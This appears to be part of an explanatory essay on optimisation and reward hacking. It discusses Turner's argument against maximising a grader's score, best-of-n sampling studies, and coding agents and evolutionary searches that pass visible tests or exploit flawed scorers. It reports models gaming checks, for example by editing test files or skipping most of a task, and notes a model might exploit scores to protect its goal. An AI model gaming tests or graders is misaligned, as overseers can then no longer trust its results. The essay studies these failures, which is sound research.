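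*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it runs no search. The paper calls the training process the base optimiser, and it calls a trained model a mesa-optimiser if the model is itself an optimiser. Designers can build the search in, as they do in chess programs, or training might produce it without anyone intending it.

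### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, thought this definition left out an important kind of optimiser. His *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two clusters of optimisers. Selection processes try many options, get feedback on each and output the best one. Controllers act only once and adjust along the way, like a heat-seeking missile, which can correct its course in flight but can't start again if it misses.

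Selection and control often occur together. A chess game is a control problem because nobody can take a move back, but the program picks each move by selecting among simulated ones. Demski considers this the best known way to build a powerful controller. But the inner search can only be as good as the program's model of the world, because it finds the plan that scores best in the model, while V depends on what the plan does in reality.

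Demski also describes how search depends on the compute needed to evaluate each option. If evaluating options is infeasible, a system has to produce a good one at the first attempt. If evaluation takes almost no compute, the system can check every option and output the one that scores highest, which is argmax. Automated tests take little compute, so coding agents can check many options and get much closer to argmax.

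He classifies gradient descent firmly as selection, since developers care only about the final weights. David Manheim places it somewhere between the two. He thinks it is still selection in nearly all applications, but it moves through the space, and its current position determines what it examines next. Manheim's classification is more useful for judging mildness, because the restraint people attribute to gradient descent comes from that movement. A planner that lists options and compares their scores doesn't have to move from one to the next, so it can choose a distant exploit as easily as a nearby one.

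Manheim adds that mistakes in control are often irreversible. Engineers can simulate a thousand bad rockets without harm, but they can't undo a launch. Similarly, if an exploit appears during training, developers can correct it before release, but one that a deployed agent finds while planning takes effect in the world.

### Turner's case against maximising a grader's score

Alex Turner's argument about unexplored rewards was about training, but in 2022 he made a separate argument about what a trained agent should be trying to do. He imagines an agent with an actor, which proposes plans, and a grader, which scores them, for instance by predicting how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the actor aims only for a high grade, a plan that fools the grader can score as well as one that makes diamonds, or better. The actor then looks for the grader's errors, so the designers have built a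 system whose parts work against each other.

The risk of choosing a plan that exploits the grader grows with the number of plans searched. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. Suppose one plan in a trillion exploits a flaw in the grader to score higher than any honest plan. Argmax over all the plans is certain to return one of these 100 million. Someone who thinks of three ordinary plans and picks the best has about 3 chances in a trillion of choosing one.

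Turner thinks agents need not be built to maximise an evaluator's grade. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about how she would evaluate his behaviour, and the other cares about working hard. They behave alike at first. As the first child gets cleverer, he notices that she approves of plans that put him near a gym teacher she finds attractive, and eventually he finds arguments that would make her approve of anything. The second child has no use for these discoveries. He still plans. For example, when his friends discuss a video game, he leaves because he expects the conversation to distract him in his maths lesson. But he isn't searching for the plan his mother would rate highest.

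Turner later clarified that he didn't object to every use of a grader. A person who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader harmlessly. Evan Hubinger pointed out that even argmax is safe if the grader gives 1 to a single specified plan and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim to cases where the designers want a plan they couldn't have specified themselves, which are most of the cases where anyone would want a powerful planner.

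One participant in the discussion gave an example that keeps the trained weights fixed and changes only the search. When asked for a 600-token essay praising a company, GPT-3 will usually write something reasonable. He expected that searching for the best-scoring 600-token text would instead produce something like the word "good" repeated 600 times.

He suggested that even a perfect model of language might assign such repetition a higher probability than any particular natural essay. Suppose a natural essay of 600 tokens has about four plausible choices for each token. There are then 4⁶⁰⁰ such essays, each with a probability of around 10⁻³⁶¹. If the model falls into a repetitive loop once in 10²⁰ tries and then continues it with a probability of 0.99 per token, the looping text has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²³. Sampling would almost never produce it, but a search for the most probable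 text would select it over every natural essay.

### Byrnes's reply, and the need to plan

Steven Byrnes replied that removing the grader only hides the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and trains an agent that values diamonds directly. The agent's concept of a diamond may differ slightly from the programmer's. The agent might then find an easy way to make stones that fit its own concept but not the programmer's. It would think it had found a clever way to make more diamonds, but the programmer would see an exploit. Byrnes thought Turner's objections really applied to simple, unchanging graders that face a huge range of options. After the two talked, Turner attributed much of their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

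Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, similarly argued that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because something had to produce those plans. If the developers accidentally rewarded the agent for pictures of diamonds, its few plans may all be for making pictures.

Turner's answer was that values don't have to be perfect. An agent with a slightly wrong concept of diamonds may come across a case where the concept fails, but it isn't looking for one. This is persuasive if such cases are scattered at random, but less so if ordinary efforts to improve efficiency lead towards them. In an example of Shah's, an agent that runs fleets of diamond factories finds a process that saves energy but adds impurities, so it must decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Every further saving raises the same question, so the search for efficiency keeps leading the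 agent to borderline cases even though it isn't trying to exploit flaws in its concept.

Another objection was that capable agents need to plan. One critic noted that generating several plans and picking the best works well, that people will do it, and that nobody has a safe substitute. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about these questions, worried that an agent trying to approximate argmax would beat one that wasn't.

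Turner replied that argmax over all plans is wasteful as well as dangerous, but that he wasn't against planning. An agent that considers everything has to defend its judgement against the most misleading ideas possible, so a sensible agent would leave large parts of the space of plans unexplored. Wei Dai answered that people already do this and still talk themselves into cults and mad ideologies. He added that an AI system as capable as a whole society might need to do as much thinking as one, and would encounter correspondingly more bad ideas. Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed.

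The disagreement then depends largely on how many plans a useful agent must consider and what share of them would fool it. Turner has the stronger argument about exhaustive search, which no real agent runs. But a computer can easily consider a million plans, so even a one-in-a-million share of misleading plans could matter.

### What GPT-3 never learned to want

Quintin Pope offered GPT-3 as evidence that optimising a system heavily for a score doesn't make it pursue that score. OpenAI trained GPT-3 extensively to reduce its loss, meaning its error in predicting text, yet the model doesn't act as if it wanted a low loss. If asked to choose its own training texts, Pope said, it wouldn't pick the most predictable ones. Similarly, he argued, people's visual systems learn by reducing prediction error, but people don't spend their days in dark rooms to avoid surprises.

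The example does show that we can't simply infer what a model seeks from how developers trained it. But GPT-3 could not lower its loss during training by choosing easier texts, because the developers fixed the data in advance and its prediction about one text did not affect which text came next. Gradient descent therefore never reinforced a tendency to seek easy texts.

Reinforcement learning on outcomes removes that barrier because the model's actions help determine what gets scored. Editing a test file, for example, raises the reward. Pope's example still shows that a model need not represent its training score as a goal, but here it gives no reason to expect that a model won't learn illegitimate ways to raise the score. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues studied sided with the grader more as training went on.

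High reward doesn't show which motive a model has acquired. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that reinforcement learning could favour the behaviour of a model that wants reward itself, a model with a collection of habits for different contexts, or a model with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Only the first would search for flaws in the score because it values the score itself, though the third might search for them to protect its goal.

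### More samples, worse answers

Best-of-n sampling is a common way to add a search after training. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured its effect as the number of samples n grew to 512. A language model with 3 billion parameters generated n answers to each reasoning question, and a reward model chose one. V was whether the chosen answer was correct. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

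| Test | Reward model | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

No weights changed, and drawing more answers can't make it less likely that a correct one is among them, so the whole decline comes from how the search chose among the answers. On BBH-Hard, the search eventually picked a wrong answer to more than 98 per cent of the questions while staying within 5.2 nats of the starting model.

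"Caution" is a penalty on atypical answers. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K questions. When the network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can judge reliably, so they subtract the prediction error from the score. The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BBH-Hard. On the two tests that the small network had not been trained for, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best, which suggests that the reward model's high scores meant little there.

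More samples don't always hurt. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the statistics of extreme values to work out when accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples, n, and when reward hacking sets in. To see why the extremes matter, suppose half of a model's answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones.

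| Score | Samples needed to exceed it once, on average | Chance that an answer with this score is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 67% |
| 4 | 83 | 14% |
| 6 | 1,500 | 0.07% |

Correct answers score higher on average, so a little selection helps. But the scores of wrong answers vary more, so a wrong answer nearly always has the highest score once n is large. If the scores of wrong answers varied less than those of correct answers, accuracy would keep improving as n grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats n as one example of a setting that raises both the average U and the KL divergence when increased. To find the right value, developers need some way to measure V, such as a set of questions with known answers.

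### Agents that keep trying

An agent that retries until the tests pass is also selecting, because it discards its failed attempts. Suppose each attempt at a task has a 1 per cent chance of producing an honest solution and a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a cheat that passes. Then 9 per cent of the programs the agent submits are cheats. On a task where honest solutions are 100 times as rare, 91 per cent of submissions are cheats, even though the agent is no more likely to cheat on any single attempt.

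In the *SpecBench* experiments, Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between visible and hidden test scores at each step of the outer search. More steps did not reliably close it. The average gap in the middle half of the runs never reached zero, and with Codex and Claude Code it started smaller and grew in later steps. The gap at the 90th percentile, representing the bad cases, stayed high and often increased. Always keeping the best version so far made the typical gap grow less but didn't eliminate it.

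The gap at the 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks that needed fewer than 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on those that needed more than 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In many of the failures, the program's features worked separately but not together, so a good deal of the gap reflects a lack of ability rather than exploitation of the tests. Still, among programs that pass the visible tests, selecting on those tests does not favor the ones that would also pass the hidden tests.

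Long reasoning may contain a similar search if a model drafts several approaches and keeps the one it judges best. The effect of this search is hard to isolate because the models that reason at length have usually had the most reinforcement learning too. Thaman found that cheating increased with the number of linked steps in a task, and increased faster in these models. Most of the rise came at the fifth step, where the tasks also began to depend on hidden data or on the grader's own calculations, so the agents could no longer check their work. This change may explain the jump better than the number of steps does.

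Evolutionary search goes further by building new attempts from the most successful earlier ones. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator supplied by the user scores them. The system gives some of the better programs back to the model as material for the next generation. When AlphaEvolve is used for mathematics, the programs are usually search methods themselves, and each has a fixed time to find the best construction it can. Gradient descent trained the language model, but the final result also depends on two further layers of selection, one among programs and one among the constructions each program finds.

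*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) audited this kind of search on five tasks. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a transaction-scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the score it produced. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, the simulator calculated costs from network data that the program itself had submitted, so some programs were scored at only a fraction of their true cost. Rerunning them gave the same low cost, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the exploit.

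The same audit compared evolutionary search with independent sampling at the same number of tokens. With exploits removed, evolution did better by 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, which all involved one geometry problem. The quality of the scorer mattered more for safety than the search method. On one task, all three evolutionary methods would have delivered an exploit if the top candidate had been returned without a separate check, whereas the scorers for the two geometry tasks checked the programs' output properly.

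### What is left of mildness

Gentle training can still help when a search makes the final choice, by keeping exploits rare among the options. The best-of-n bound then implies a low risk for a modest number of samples, but this protection shrinks in proportion to the number of samples. It shrinks much faster when each round starts from the last round's winners, because the search then builds many new candidates from any exploit that wins.

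The other supposed sources of restraint don't apply to the final choice. A planner or a best-of-n selector doesn't move through weight space in small steps, and an exploit scores the same whether or not it sits in a flat region of that space. Turner's proposal could limit the damage by producing agents that don't look for a grader's errors, but it relies on training the right values into them, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee.

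Exploits may not even be rare when developers use the same flawed score twice, first as the reward in training and then to choose among the trained model's answers. If training raises an exploit's frequency from one in a million attempts to one in 100, the behaviour may still look mild, but the exploit will probably appear among 100 samples. If it also has the top score, the search will select it.
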